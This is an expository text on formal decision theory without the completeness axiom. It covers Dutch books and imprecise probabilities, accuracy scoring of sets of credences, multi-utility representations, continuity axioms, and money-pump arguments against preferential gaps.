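Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies the same premise in a version of the theorem by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Three of Halpern's conditions are that a bettor prefers a set of bets that always pays more, that her preferences are transitive, and that preferences between individual bets carry over to packages of them. The fourth, Complementarity, requires her to rank every bet against its opposite. The opposite of a ticket on X at price α is a ticket on not-X at price 1 − α, which has the same payoffs as selling the first ticket. Complementarity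 is weaker than completeness over all options, because it doesn't require her to compare a bet on rain with a bet on an election. Together with the other three conditions, however, it forces her prices to be probabilities.

Bradley thinks Complementarity is unreasonable when evidence is scarce. In his example, an urn contains 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. An extremely cautious bettor might pay nothing for a ticket on yellow, since there may be no yellow marbles, and nothing for a ticket on blue for the same reason. Complementarity then requires her to pay 0.9 for a ticket against yellow and 0.9 for one against blue. She would also pay 0.6 for a ticket against red, because she knows that 70 marbles are not red. The three tickets cost 2.4 and exactly two of them will pay, so she loses 0.4 whichever colour is drawn. The mistake is to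 treat her refusal to bet on yellow as confidence that yellow won't be drawn, when she refused because she had little evidence either way.

One could reply that if she were forced to take one side of every bet, she would have to obey the laws of probability or face a sure loss. Bradley agrees, but doubts that her forced choices would reveal her beliefs. If she could trade only at prices of 0 and 1, she would have to bet as if she were certain of everything, but nobody would infer that she was.

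### Separate buying and selling prices

The statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961 that a person could have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it. Peter Williams developed the idea independently in the 1970s, and Peter Walley built a general theory on it in 1991. A woman might pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on some event and sell it for no less than 0.7. At 0.5 she is committed to neither. This is a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because she still doesn't want to buy if the price drops to 0.49.

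Such prices can still lead to a sure loss, but the condition for avoiding one is much weaker than de Finetti's. With finitely many states and prices, she avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one probability function gives every ticket an expected value no lower than her buying price and no higher than her selling price.

One half of the proof is immediate. Under a compatible function, every trade she has committed to has an expected gain of zero or more, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

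The other half follows the proof of the complete class theorem. Each trade can be written as a list of her gains in the different states, and G is the set of all lists that an opponent can make her accept by combining trades in any non-negative amounts. G is convex, and if she avoids a sure loss, it contains no list that is negative in every state. A hyperplane therefore separates G from the set of lists that are negative in every state. As before, dividing the hyperplane's weights by their sum gives a probability function, and no trade has a negative expected gain under that function.

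In Bradley's example, a function compatible with the three prices would have to give red at most 0.4, yellow at most 0.1 and blue at most 0.1. These add up to at most 0.6 instead of the required 1, and the bettor is certain to lose the missing 0.4.

The theorem also covers gambles with several possible payoffs. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) give an example with a bag of blue, green and red balls. One gamble pays 0 on blue, 10 on green and 5 on red, and another pays 9 on blue, 0 on green and 5 on red. A price of 5 for the first and 6 for the second may each look reasonable, but together they commit the buyer to paying 11 for a total payoff of at most 10. If she lowers the second price to 4, she avoids a sure loss, because someone certain that the ball is red would value each gamble at 5, which is at least its price.

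Without completeness, the Dutch book argument proves only that a person's prices must fit some probability function, and they may fit many. If a person must have a single price for a ticket on every proposition, as de Finetti required, only one function can fit.

Walley's theory also has a standard called coherence, which is stricter than avoiding sure loss (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017). Suppose a woman will pay 0.2 for a ticket on red and 0.3 for a ticket on blue, but claims that 0.4 is the most she would pay for a ticket on red or blue. She faces no certain loss, but she is committed to buying the same payoffs for 0.5. To be coherent, she has to raise her third price to at least 0.5. Prices are coherent exactly when there is a set of probabilities for which each buying price is the lowest expected value of its bet. Each selling price is then the highest expected value.

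Different sets of probabilities can produce the same prices for simple tickets. Wheeler describes two sets for how a tossed soup can will land. Both give the same lowest and highest probability for each of the three positions. But a gamble that wins 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands upside down has a lowest selling price of 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other.

### Two tickets at 0.6

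A buying price is the most that a person is committed to paying, but she may be permitted to pay more. Suppose her set of probabilities for an event E runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone offers her a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if E occurs. Its expected gain is between −0.3 and 0.1. Under the unanimity rule, she has no preference between buying it and doing nothing, so the Maximization Rule permits her to buy it. A ticket on not-E for 0.6 has the same range of expected gains, so she may buy that too. If she buys both, she pays 1.2 and receives exactly 1, a certain loss of 0.2.

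The theorem about prices does not rule this out, because she is not committed to buying either ticket at more than 0.3. If she knows about both offers and treats them as one decision, however, she has four plans to compare:

| Plan | Gain if E | Gain if not-E | Range of expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only the ticket on E | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| Buy only the ticket on not-E | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
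| Buy both | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Buying neither ticket is better than buying both whether or not E occurs, so it is better under every probability in her set. She therefore strictly prefers buying neither, and the Maximization Rule forbids buying both but permits the other three plans. The rule gives a different answer when she decides on each ticket separately, because the two purchases are acceptable under different probabilities. The ticket on E is worth at least 0.6 only if the probability of E is at least 0.6, and the ticket on not-E is worth that much only if the probability of E is at most 0.4.

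Someone with a single probability never has this problem. No number is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so she would never willingly buy both tickets, even if she considered each without knowing about the other. An agent with a set of probabilities has to consider the whole plan. If the second offer comes unexpectedly after she has bought the first ticket, her rule for sequences of choices determines what she should do.

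A person with gaps can miss a certain gain in the same way. The philosopher Adam Elga made this case in 2010 with two bets on a coin of unknown bias, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A person whose probabilities for heads run from 0 to 1 may refuse each bet, though together they guarantee her 5. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with sets of probabilities could forbid her to refuse both, but he later acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do. Other philosophers think that refusing both can be permissible. Wheeler similarly accepts that an agent with separate prices must avoid a sure loss but may forgo a sure gain.

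De Finetti and Savage raised a version of this objection in 1962. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, restate it in euros. A vendor offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 tickets on its complement at the same prices. Someone who gives the event a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest on its complement. Someone whose probabilities for the event range from 0.53 to 0.73, and who buys only tickets she is sure are worth their price, buys 53 and 27.

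| Buyer | Tickets bought | Cost | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.63 | 63 and 37 | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| Probabilities from 0.53 to 0.73 | 53 and 27 | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |

The second buyer is €90 worse off whatever happens. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that de Finetti and Savage made her judge each ticket separately, which works only for someone with a single probability. If she compares whole combinations of tickets, she can see that another combination dominates hers, and she may choose the same 100 tickets as the first buyer. This is a good answer if all the tickets are offered at once, as in the example, but it helps less if she is offered them one at a time.

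### Accuracy instead of money

A guaranteed loss of money is a practical misfortune, and some philosophers doubt that it shows anything wrong with a belief as a belief. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that concerns only accuracy. He measured how far credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers, are from the truth, where a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one 0.

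A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squares of these distances. If a man has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, his penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. His credences break the probability laws. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 obey them and have a lower penalty, 0.5, in either case. Credences of 0.3 and 0.3 also break the laws, and their penalty is 0.58. Unlike de Finetti's betting argument, this argument doesn't require anyone to sell a ticket.

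The general result holds for strictly proper measures, under which anyone whose credences obey the probability laws expects them to be more accurate than any alternative credences in the same propositions. The Brier score is strictly proper, which is why the forecaster with the coin did best by announcing her own probability. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect to do best by announcing 1. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo 2023) summarises the dominance results. Credences that violate the probability laws are less accurate in every state than some that obey them, and no credences dominate those that obey the laws.

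The argument assumes completeness in two places. First, it assumes that a person has a numerical credence in each proposition, which implies that she can say of any two propositions which is more likely, or that they are equally likely. Second, it assumes that a score, a non-negative real number, can measure the inaccuracy of any belief state. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler list this as a separate postulate in *Scoring imprecise credences*. Since any two numbers are comparable, the postulate gives a complete ranking of belief states by accuracy within each state of the world. Wald's theory made the same assumption about losses.

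The postulate is plausible for single credences. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain was closer to the truth than one of 0.5. But suppose one person had a credence of 0.5 and another had a set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. It isn't obvious that either was more accurate, or that they were equally accurate. A credence of 0.51 would have been slightly more accurate than 0.5, but this improvement need not settle how 0.51 compares with the set. A numerical score rules out this pattern, which is that of a preferential gap.

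### Scoring a set of probabilities

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score for sets of probabilities is strictly proper. Miriam Schoenfield published a simple version of the result in 2017, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalised it.

Their version uses two principles about which belief states a rational person can regard as rational, judging by accuracy alone. Strict immodesty requires her to regard only her own belief state as rational. Admissibility requires that if she regards one belief state as rational, she also regards as rational any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth. These principles conflict with a numerical score even when there is only one proposition. Let the penalty for a credence of q in rain be (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, and suppose that someone with the set of credences from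 0.3 to 0.7 has a penalty of x if it rains and y if it doesn't.

1. If x is no greater than 1, some single credence q has the same penalty as the set if it rains, because (1 − q)² takes every value from 1 down to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1. If x is greater than 1, a credence of 0 is at least as accurate as the set in both cases, so step 3 applies to it.
2. If it doesn't rain, the penalty for q is q². Either y ≥ q² or y < q².
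3. If y ≥ q², the single credence is at least as accurate as the set whatever the weather. By admissibility, the person with the set must regard that credence as rational too.
4. If y < q², the set is at least as accurate as the single credence whatever the weather, so a person with that credence must regard the set as rational.

Strict immodesty therefore fails for one of them. Both steps depend on completeness. Step 1 assumes that some credence exactly matches the set's accuracy if it rains, and step 2 assumes that the two penalties are comparable. If accuracy is only partly ordered, either step may fail.

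Two possible scores show the difficulty. If the set's penalty is the average of the penalties for 0.3 and 0.7, the set scores 0.29 whether or not it rains. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 in both cases, so it is always more accurate than the set. If the set's penalty is instead that of its most accurate probability, the set scores 0.09 in both cases and is always more accurate than 0.5. But then a set from 0 to 1 has no penalty, so someone who knew nothing about the weather would count as perfectly accurate.

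Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce would relax the requirement of a numerical measure, since he defends both the accuracy argument and sets of probabilities. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb would keep the accuracy principles and treat the result as another reason to reject sets of probabilities.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reject strict immodesty. They ask whether someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain must think that a credence of 0.901 is irrational. They require only that a rational person regard her own belief state as one of the rational ones, and they characterise the measures that satisfy this weaker condition.

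Pérez Carballo's work gives some independent support for weakening the principle. Even people with single probabilities can't always expect their own credences to be more accurate than every alternative, if the alternatives include having opinions about fewer things. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who is unsure about rain expects a lower penalty if she has no opinion about whether it will rain and is certain only that it will either rain or not.

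### The case for one number

However, weakening immodesty doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer a set. A defender of single probabilities can point out that, by step 3, some single credence is at least as accurate as the set whatever the truth, unless the score is generous to sets. A single credence is also easier to use, because a person who has one can consider each bet as it comes, without remembering her earlier purchases or guessing the next offer, and she will never buy both tickets at 0.6. This matters because people rarely see all their future choices at once.

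De Finetti and Savage also thought that an interval of prices reflects a person's incomplete knowledge of her own opinions, not a special kind of belief, and that she would find a single price if she thought harder. Similarly, someone who knows only the lengths of a triangle's longest and shortest sides can calculate limits for its area, but the triangle still has an exact area.

The analogy assumes there is a single price to find. Vicig and Seidenfeld test this assumption against an urn in which one third of the chips are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected utility with one hidden probability function, the first preference would require the probability of black to be below 1/3, and the second would require the probability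 of yellow to be below 1/3. But the two must add up to 2/3. De Finetti could still call these preferences irrational, but he couldn't explain them as vague reports of a single probability.

Using a single probability still has a practical advantage, whichever one a person uses. The woman whose evidence supports anything from 0.3 to 0.7 could adopt 0.5 and buy neither ticket, or adopt 0.65 and buy only the ticket on E. Either number would protect her from the certain loss of buying both tickets, so avoiding that loss gives her no reason to regard either number as her actual degree of belief.

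## What the other axioms deliver without completeness

The axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness still constrain someone a great deal, though she can satisfy them without having a single probability function or utility function. Roughly, she must choose as if she were consulting a committee of expected utility maximisers and had a preference only when all of them agreed, and adding completeness reduces the committee to one member.

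### Sets of utility functions

Suppose first that the probabilities are known, so that the options are lotteries. Aumann's theorem gives the cocoa drinker a utility function that respects her preferences but also ranks pairs between which she has none. A set of utility functions, U, avoids these extra rankings. X ≿ Y if and only if

Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o) for every u in U.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) credits Aumann, and later Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, with axioms for representations of this kind.

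Let coffee have utility 0 and tea utility 1, and suppose U contains a function for every utility of cocoa from 0.3 to 0.7. A lottery that yields tea with probability t and coffee otherwise has an expected utility of t under all these functions. The drinker therefore prefers the lottery if t is at least 0.7, prefers the cocoa if t is at most 0.3, and has a gap if t is in between.

The theorem requires independence in both directions: X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z. The proof for finitely many outcomes resembles that of the complete class theorem.

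1. Describe the exchange of Y for X by the change it makes to the probability of each outcome. Exchanging cocoa for an even lottery of coffee and tea changes the three probabilities by −1, 0.5 and 0.5.
2. By independence, only the proportions of these changes matter. Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery scales all the changes down by the same factor, and the third lottery cancels out.
3. By independence and transitivity, an agent who accepts two exchanges also accepts their sum. The acceptable exchanges therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members.
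4. Continuity, in the form that a limit of acceptable exchanges is acceptable, makes the cone closed. For each unacceptable exchange there is then a hyperplane through the origin with the whole cone on one side and that exchange on the other.
5. The hyperplane's weights, one for each outcome, serve as utilities. Acceptable exchanges have expected gains of zero or more under these utilities, and the unacceptable exchange has an expected loss. One such function for each unacceptable exchange gives the set U.

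If preferences are complete, the agent accepts each exchange or its reverse. Unless she is indifferent between all lotteries, the cone then fills half the space, with a single hyperplane as its boundary. U contains only one function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Completeness means that cocoa has one value for the drinker, such as 0.45, and that she is indifferent at exactly one value of t. The other axioms give her no reason to choose 0.45 rather than 0.55.

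The set U is not unique. The two functions that value cocoa at 0.3 and 0.7 represent the same preferences as the whole range, because whenever both rank two options the same way, so does every average of them. A representation of this general kind doesn't require transitivity either. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that independence alone yields a more complicated form of expected utility.

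### Sets of probabilities, and of pairs

If the probabilities of the states are unknown, an option assigns a lottery to each state. Truman Bewley kept all of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms except completeness and replaced the single probability function with a set Π, as Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, explains. In Bewley's model, X ≻ Y if and only if

Σ π(s)·u(X(s)) > Σ π(s)·u(Y(s)) for every π in Π,

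where u(X(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that X yields in state s. This is the unanimity rule with a single utility function. Because there is only one u, the agent can still rank any two lotteries whose results don't depend on the state. Bewley's model therefore drops completeness for beliefs and keeps it for values.

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) proposes a way to measure how incomplete an agent's beliefs are. It compares a bet on an event with a lottery that offers the same prizes at a known chance of winning. If the agent's probabilities for the event run from 0.3 to 0.7, she has no strict preference when the known chance lies in that range, and the measure is the width of the range, 0.4. For an agent with complete preferences, it is 0.

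Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both beliefs and values to be incomplete. Their representation uses a set of pairs, each with a probability function π and a utility function u. X ≻ Y only if X has the higher expected utility under every pair. Such sets are awkward to work with because the average of two pairs need not be a pair.

Suppose a couple consult two advisers about a holiday and prefer one plan to another only if both advisers do. Both advisers give staying at home a utility of 0 and the seaside a utility of 1, whatever the weather. They disagree about the chance of rain and the value of the mountains. We can average their views by multiplying each adviser's probability for each kind of weather by that adviser's utility for the mountains, then taking the mean across the two advisers.

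| | First adviser | Second adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rain × utility of mountains | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Probability of dry weather × utility of mountains | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Utility of mountains if it rains | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Utility of mountains if it is dry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The average agrees with every preference the advisers share, so adding it to the set would not change the couple's preferences. But it makes the mountains more than twice as valuable in the rain, though neither adviser thinks the weather affects the mountains' value. A set that contains only pairs therefore need not be convex, so Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane could not easily use hyperplanes in their proof.

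Nau restored convexity by allowing utilities to vary with the state. Each member of his set V assigns a number v(s, o) to receiving outcome o in state s. If p_X(s, o) is the probability that X yields outcome o in state s, then X ≿ Y if and only if

Σ p_X(s, o)·v(s, o) ≥ Σ p_Y(s, o)·v(s, o) for every v in V,

where the sums run over all combinations of a state and an outcome.

Anscombe and Aumann also had an axiom that roughly requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state. With completeness, V has one member, and this axiom makes it the product of a probability and a utility that doesn't vary with the state. Without completeness, the axiom guarantees only that V contains at least one such product. So completeness helps to separate the agent's beliefs from her values, as well as shrinking V.

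### Two rules for choosing

A representation by a set doesn't determine what an agent should do when the set's members rank the options differently. The Maximization Rule permits every maximal option, whereas Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, requires an option to be best under at least one member of the set. If the agent's probabilities for the first state run from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, only the Maximization Rule permits choosing (4, 4) from the menu (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4).

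| Option | Expected utility at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss between the first two | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the coin, (4, 4) is maximal. It is better than (10, 0) at probability 0.3 and better than (0, 10) at probability 0.7, so she strictly prefers neither option to (4, 4). But E-admissibility excludes it because it is not best under any probability. If she can toss a coin, she strictly prefers the toss to (4, 4), so both rules exclude it.

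The rules disagree only if her probabilities are spread widely enough. If they ran from 0.45 to 0.55, (10, 0) would be worth at least 4.5, and she would prefer it to (4, 4) even without a coin. (4, 4) is maximal only if the set contains a probability of 0.4 or less and another of 0.6 or more.

The argument for E-admissibility is that she would reject (4, 4) whichever probability she settled on. But she hasn't settled on one, and (4, 4) guarantees her 4, while either of the others might leave her with nothing. E-admissibility also can't be reduced to preferences between pairs of options. It permits (4, 4) when the only alternative is (10, 0) or (0, 10), but not when both are available. An agent who follows it may therefore have to reject an option even though she prefers no other available option to it. An argument from dominated options can't show that she must reject (4, 4), since she regards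 no other option as better until a mixture of the other two is available.

### What a single choice reveals

In the example, the two rules agree once the agent can randomise. They also agree for any agent with one utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities, if the menu consists of finitely many options and all their mixtures. An option is then maximal if and only if it is best under some probability in the set.

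One direction is immediate, because an option that is best under some probability can't be worse than another under all of them. For the other direction, suppose x is not best under any probability in the set. For each probability, some option beats x, but it may be a different option each time. Imagine a game in which one player picks an option y to maximize its expected advantage over x, and her opponent picks a probability from the set to minimize that advantage. If she moves second, she can always secure a positive advantage. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she can secure the same advantage if she moves first, so some single option beats x under every probability, and x is not maximal. When x is (4, 4), the coin toss beats it under every probability.

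An observer who sees one choice from such a menu therefore can't tell the agent from a Bayesian, because some single probability makes the choice optimal. Two choices may be enough to tell them apart. Suppose the agent takes (10, 0) over (0, 10), and later takes (0, 10) over (11, 0). Both rules permit both choices if her probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7. A Bayesian couldn't make both choices with the same probability, because the first requires at least 0.5 and the second at most 10/21, or about 0.48. The observer would still have to rule out that the agent had changed her mind in between.

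The two rules agree only if the set of probabilities is convex. Suppose the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, and the menu consists of (10, 0), (0, 10), (6, 6) and their mixtures. Under each probability, one of the first two options is worth 7, so (6, 6) is never best. But no mixture beats it under both probabilities, so it is maximal. A Bayesian with probability 0.5 would choose (6, 6), but 0.5 is not in the set.

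If the agent's values are also incomplete, a single choice may distinguish her from a Bayesian with a fixed utility function. The woman in the earlier example plans to take the album if the egg comes with a dollar, and the egg if it doesn't. Suppose her probabilities that there will be a dollar run from 0.3 to 0.7, and that she may randomise. A better plan would have to raise her chance of taking the egg when there is a dollar by some amount a, and her chance of taking the album when there isn't by some amount b. With her first utility function and a probability of 0.3, this is an improvement only if 3.3a > 7b. With her second and a probability of 0.7, it is one only if 3b > 6.3a. So a would have to be more than twice b, and b more than twice a, which is impossible. Her plan is therefore maximal, but no Bayesian with a fixed utility function who valued the dollar and thought both cases possible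 would choose it.

### How completeness returns through continuity

These representations rely on continuity axioms, which usually receive much less attention than completeness. One kind requires that if each of a series of options is at least as good as Z, so is the option that the series approaches. Another kind, which economists call Archimedean, requires a strict preference to remain after a small enough change. The standard versions of the two are equivalent given completeness and independence. If completeness isn't assumed, they are not equivalent, and together they can imply that preferences are complete.

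Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved this without assuming that the options are lotteries. As Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, set out the theorem, ≿ is complete if it meets the following conditions:

- ≿ is transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
- The agent strictly prefers at least one option to another.
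- The options form a connected space, which means that no one can divide them into two non-empty open sets with no common member.
- For every option x, the set of options at least as good as x is closed, and so is the set of options that x is at least as good as.
- For every option x, the set of options strictly better than x is open, and so is the set of options strictly worse than x.

A closed set contains all its limits, and a member of an open set stays in the set after any small enough change. The proof twice uses the fact that, in a connected space, a set that is both open and closed is either empty or the whole space.

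1. Suppose a ≻ b. Let S be the set of options z such that a ≻ z or z ≻ b. S is open. It doesn't change if ≿ replaces ≻ in its definition, because an option indifferent to a is strictly better than b, and one indifferent to b is strictly worse than a. S is therefore closed as well. Since it contains b, it contains every option.
2. Now suppose there is a gap between x and y. By step 1, a ≻ x or x ≻ b. If a ≻ x, applying step 1 to a and x shows that a ≻ y or y ≻ x. The gap rules out y ≻ x, so a is strictly better than both x and y.
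3. Let T be the set of all options strictly better than both x and y. T is open. It too doesn't change if "at least as good as" replaces "strictly better than", because an option that was indifferent to x and at least as good as y would make x at least as good as y. So T is closed. It contains a and must therefore contain every option, including x. But x is not strictly better than itself, so there was no gap.
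4. If x ≻ b instead, the same argument works with better and worse reversed.

Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, applied the theorem to lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Suppose ≿ is transitive and satisfies independence in both directions, every lottery is at least as good as itself, and there is at least one strict preference. Then any two of these conditions imply the third:

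- Completeness.
- Mixture continuity, an axiom of Israel Herstein and John Milnor: for all lotteries X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities α for which αX + (1 − α)Y ≿ Z is closed.
- The Archimedean axiom: if X ≻ Y, then for every lottery Z there is an α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αX + (1 − α)Z ≻ Y.

Dubra proved that, under independence, the last two conditions give the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires. Dropping independence would not make room for incomplete preferences, though. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, derived completeness from the two continuity conditions without independence, using only a weak form of transitivity.

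Dubra's Archimedean axiom is stronger than the continuity axiom listed earlier because it covers a Z that is incomparable with Y, as well as a Z that is worse than Y. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, kept mixture continuity but weakened the Archimedean axiom to the usual version. Some gaps are then possible, but if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, X must be comparable with Z. This still rules out the gap between the egg and the album. Receiving both is better than receiving either alone, so it is comparable with each, and the egg and the album must therefore be comparable with each other.

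### Which continuity axiom to weaken

The cocoa drinker shows why one of the axioms has to fail. Once the chance of tea rises above 0.7, she no longer has a gap and strictly prefers the lottery to cocoa. If she also has that preference at exactly 0.7, she loses it when the chance of tea drops by any amount, which violates even the usual Archimedean axiom. If she has it only above 0.7, she violates mixture continuity, because she prefers the lottery at every chance above 0.7 but not at 0.7 itself. An agent with complete preferences avoids the problem by being indifferent at the boundary.

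The choice between the axioms corresponds to the choice between ≥ and > in the formulas above. Nau uses ≥ and gives up the Archimedean axiom, as do Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, while Bewley uses > and gives up mixture continuity. Galaabaatar and colleagues call preferences represented with ≥ "fragile" and those represented with > "flimsy". Aumann found the two axioms equally plausible and assumed something weaker than either in his own theory.

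We can keep both kinds of continuity by changing the definition of weak preference. On the definition Karni and Vierø use, X is weakly preferred to Y if everything strictly preferred to X is also strictly preferred to Y. If the drinker strictly prefers the lottery only above 0.7, then at exactly 0.7 she weakly prefers the lottery to the cocoa but not the cocoa to the lottery, and she has no strict preference. Schmeidler's theorem doesn't apply to her, because the theorem defines strict preference as weak preference in only one direction.

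McCarthy and Mikkola find it remarkable that completeness follows from the two continuity axioms, since both express the widely accepted idea that no difference in value is infinitesimal. They suggest that in some settings the case for both axioms may be strong enough to support a new argument for completeness. But it would not be a dominance argument, because the theorems don't show that the drinker loses anything by violating either axiom. The dispute is over her preference at one exact probability, and no experiment could distinguish a 70% chance of tea from a chance a billionth smaller.

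The choice between ≥ and > can matter, however, to an agent who knows nothing about the states. Suppose her probabilities for the first of two states run from 0 to 1, and she can choose (10, 5) or (10, 0). The two are equally good if the first state is certain, so the formula with > gives her no strict preference, and the Maximization Rule lets her choose (10, 0), which is statewise dominated. Under the formula with ≥, she strictly prefers (10, 5). If the first payoff of (10, 5) falls to 9.99, she has a preferential gap instead, because (10, 0) is now better when the first state is certain. This violates the Archimedean axiom, but it seems reasonable for an agent who does not rule out any probability for the first state. Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, similarly observe that the usual Archimedean condition is incompatible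 with a completely vacuous state of preference.

A defender of gaps who wants to allow such ignorance and still respect statewise dominance should therefore weaken the Archimedean axiom. If every probability function in the set gives every state a positive probability, both formulas respect statewise dominance, so she can weaken either axiom.

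## The money pump for completeness and the ways out of it

The cocoa drinker has to violate one of the continuity axioms, but nobody has shown that she loses anything by doing so. A money pump for completeness is meant to show such a loss, in which someone with a preferential gap pays for something she could have kept for free.

### Two swaps and a dollar

The simplest case has two choices. A woman owns the Fabergé egg (A), and a dealer offers to swap it for the wedding album (B). If she accepts, he will then offer to return the egg for the album and one dollar, leaving her with the egg less a dollar (A−). She knows all this from the start. She has a gap between the egg and the album, and a dollar is too little to close it, so she also has a gap between the album and A−. But she strictly prefers A to A−.

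Neither swap goes against her preferences. But making both is a dominated plan, because she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less than if she had refused the first offer.

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. She can rationally make both trades and take the loss, but she can just as rationally keep the album at the second offer. The dealer therefore can't count on a profit, since he might end up with the egg in place of the album, which he may not prefer. In a forcing pump, by contrast, rationality requires the victim to go along at every step.

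Planning ahead isn't enough to protect her. Suppose she looks at the three possible results, A, B and A−, before she starts. The Maximization Rule excludes A− because she prefers A. She decides on the album and makes the first swap. Only B and A− are now left, and if she applies the rule afresh, it permits either. Decision theorists call this way of choosing naive, because she picks a plan without asking whether she will keep to it. A myopic person, who treats each swap as the only choice she will make, can also lose the dollar.

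A more careful person uses backward induction, predicting what she would choose later and using that prediction to choose now. Here backward induction gives no definite prediction, because she might choose either B or A− at the second offer. Gustafsson argues that she should then refuse the first swap, since going on can't get her anything she prefers to the egg and might get her something worse. He calls the principle behind this Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies when a person knows what choices she faces and can either take X now or go on to a choice between X− and some Y that she doesn't prefer to X−. If she strictly prefers X to X−, she should take X.

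Anyone who follows this principle is safe from the two swaps. The principle does not help in a variant where she first chooses between two menus, one containing A− and B and the other A and B−. Whichever menu she picks, she may end up with a soured version of something she could have had unsoured. But she isn't forced into a loss here either, because each menu also contains an unsoured option.

### Paying the dealer to go away

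Gustafsson's forcing version uses the precaution principle against the person who follows it. The woman again owns the egg. The dealer announces that he will make up to four offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | Terms | Result if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First | She pays $1 and the dealer leaves | A− |
| Second | She pays $2 and the dealer leaves | A−− |
| Third | She swaps the egg for the album | B |
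| Fourth | She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | B− |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg. Sums this small never close her gap between the egg and the album. She reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer she would choose between A and B−. She has a gap between them, so she might choose either.
2. At the third offer she can have B. Refusing would lead to A or B−. She doesn't prefer A to B or to B−, and B− is worse than B, so precaution requires her to accept.
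3. At the second offer she can have A−−. Refusing would lead to B, by step 2. There is a gap here as well, so she might do either.
4. At the first offer she can have A−. Refusing would lead to A−− or B. She prefers neither to A−, and A−− is worse, so precaution requires her to accept.

She therefore pays the dealer a dollar to leave, though she could have kept the egg for free by saying no four times. If her gap also persists with larger sums, he can combine many such pumps and demand a large payment at the start.

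One might object to step 4 that if refusing the first offer is irrational, she has no reason to expect to be rational at the later ones, which she can reach only by refusing it. Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction that needs no such expectation. If she could reach all four offers without an irrational choice, steps 1 and 2 would apply and refusing the third offer would be irrational, so she couldn't reach the fourth rationally. If she could reach only the first three that way, she would accept the third, and by steps 3 and 4 it would be irrational to refuse the first. If she could reach only the first two that way, refusing the second would be irrational, so she would pay $2 there, and refusing the first offer would amount to paying $2 instead of $1. In every case, she should accept the first offer.

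### What the argument assumes

A gap that closed at the slightest souring would behave like indifference, and Gustafsson treats it as indifference. A Bayesian agent who replaced all her indifferences with such gaps would be no easier to exploit than before. He makes one substantive assumption about gaps, which is that if a gap remains after a souring of one option, it also remains after some souring of the other. The gap between the egg and the album satisfies this assumption.

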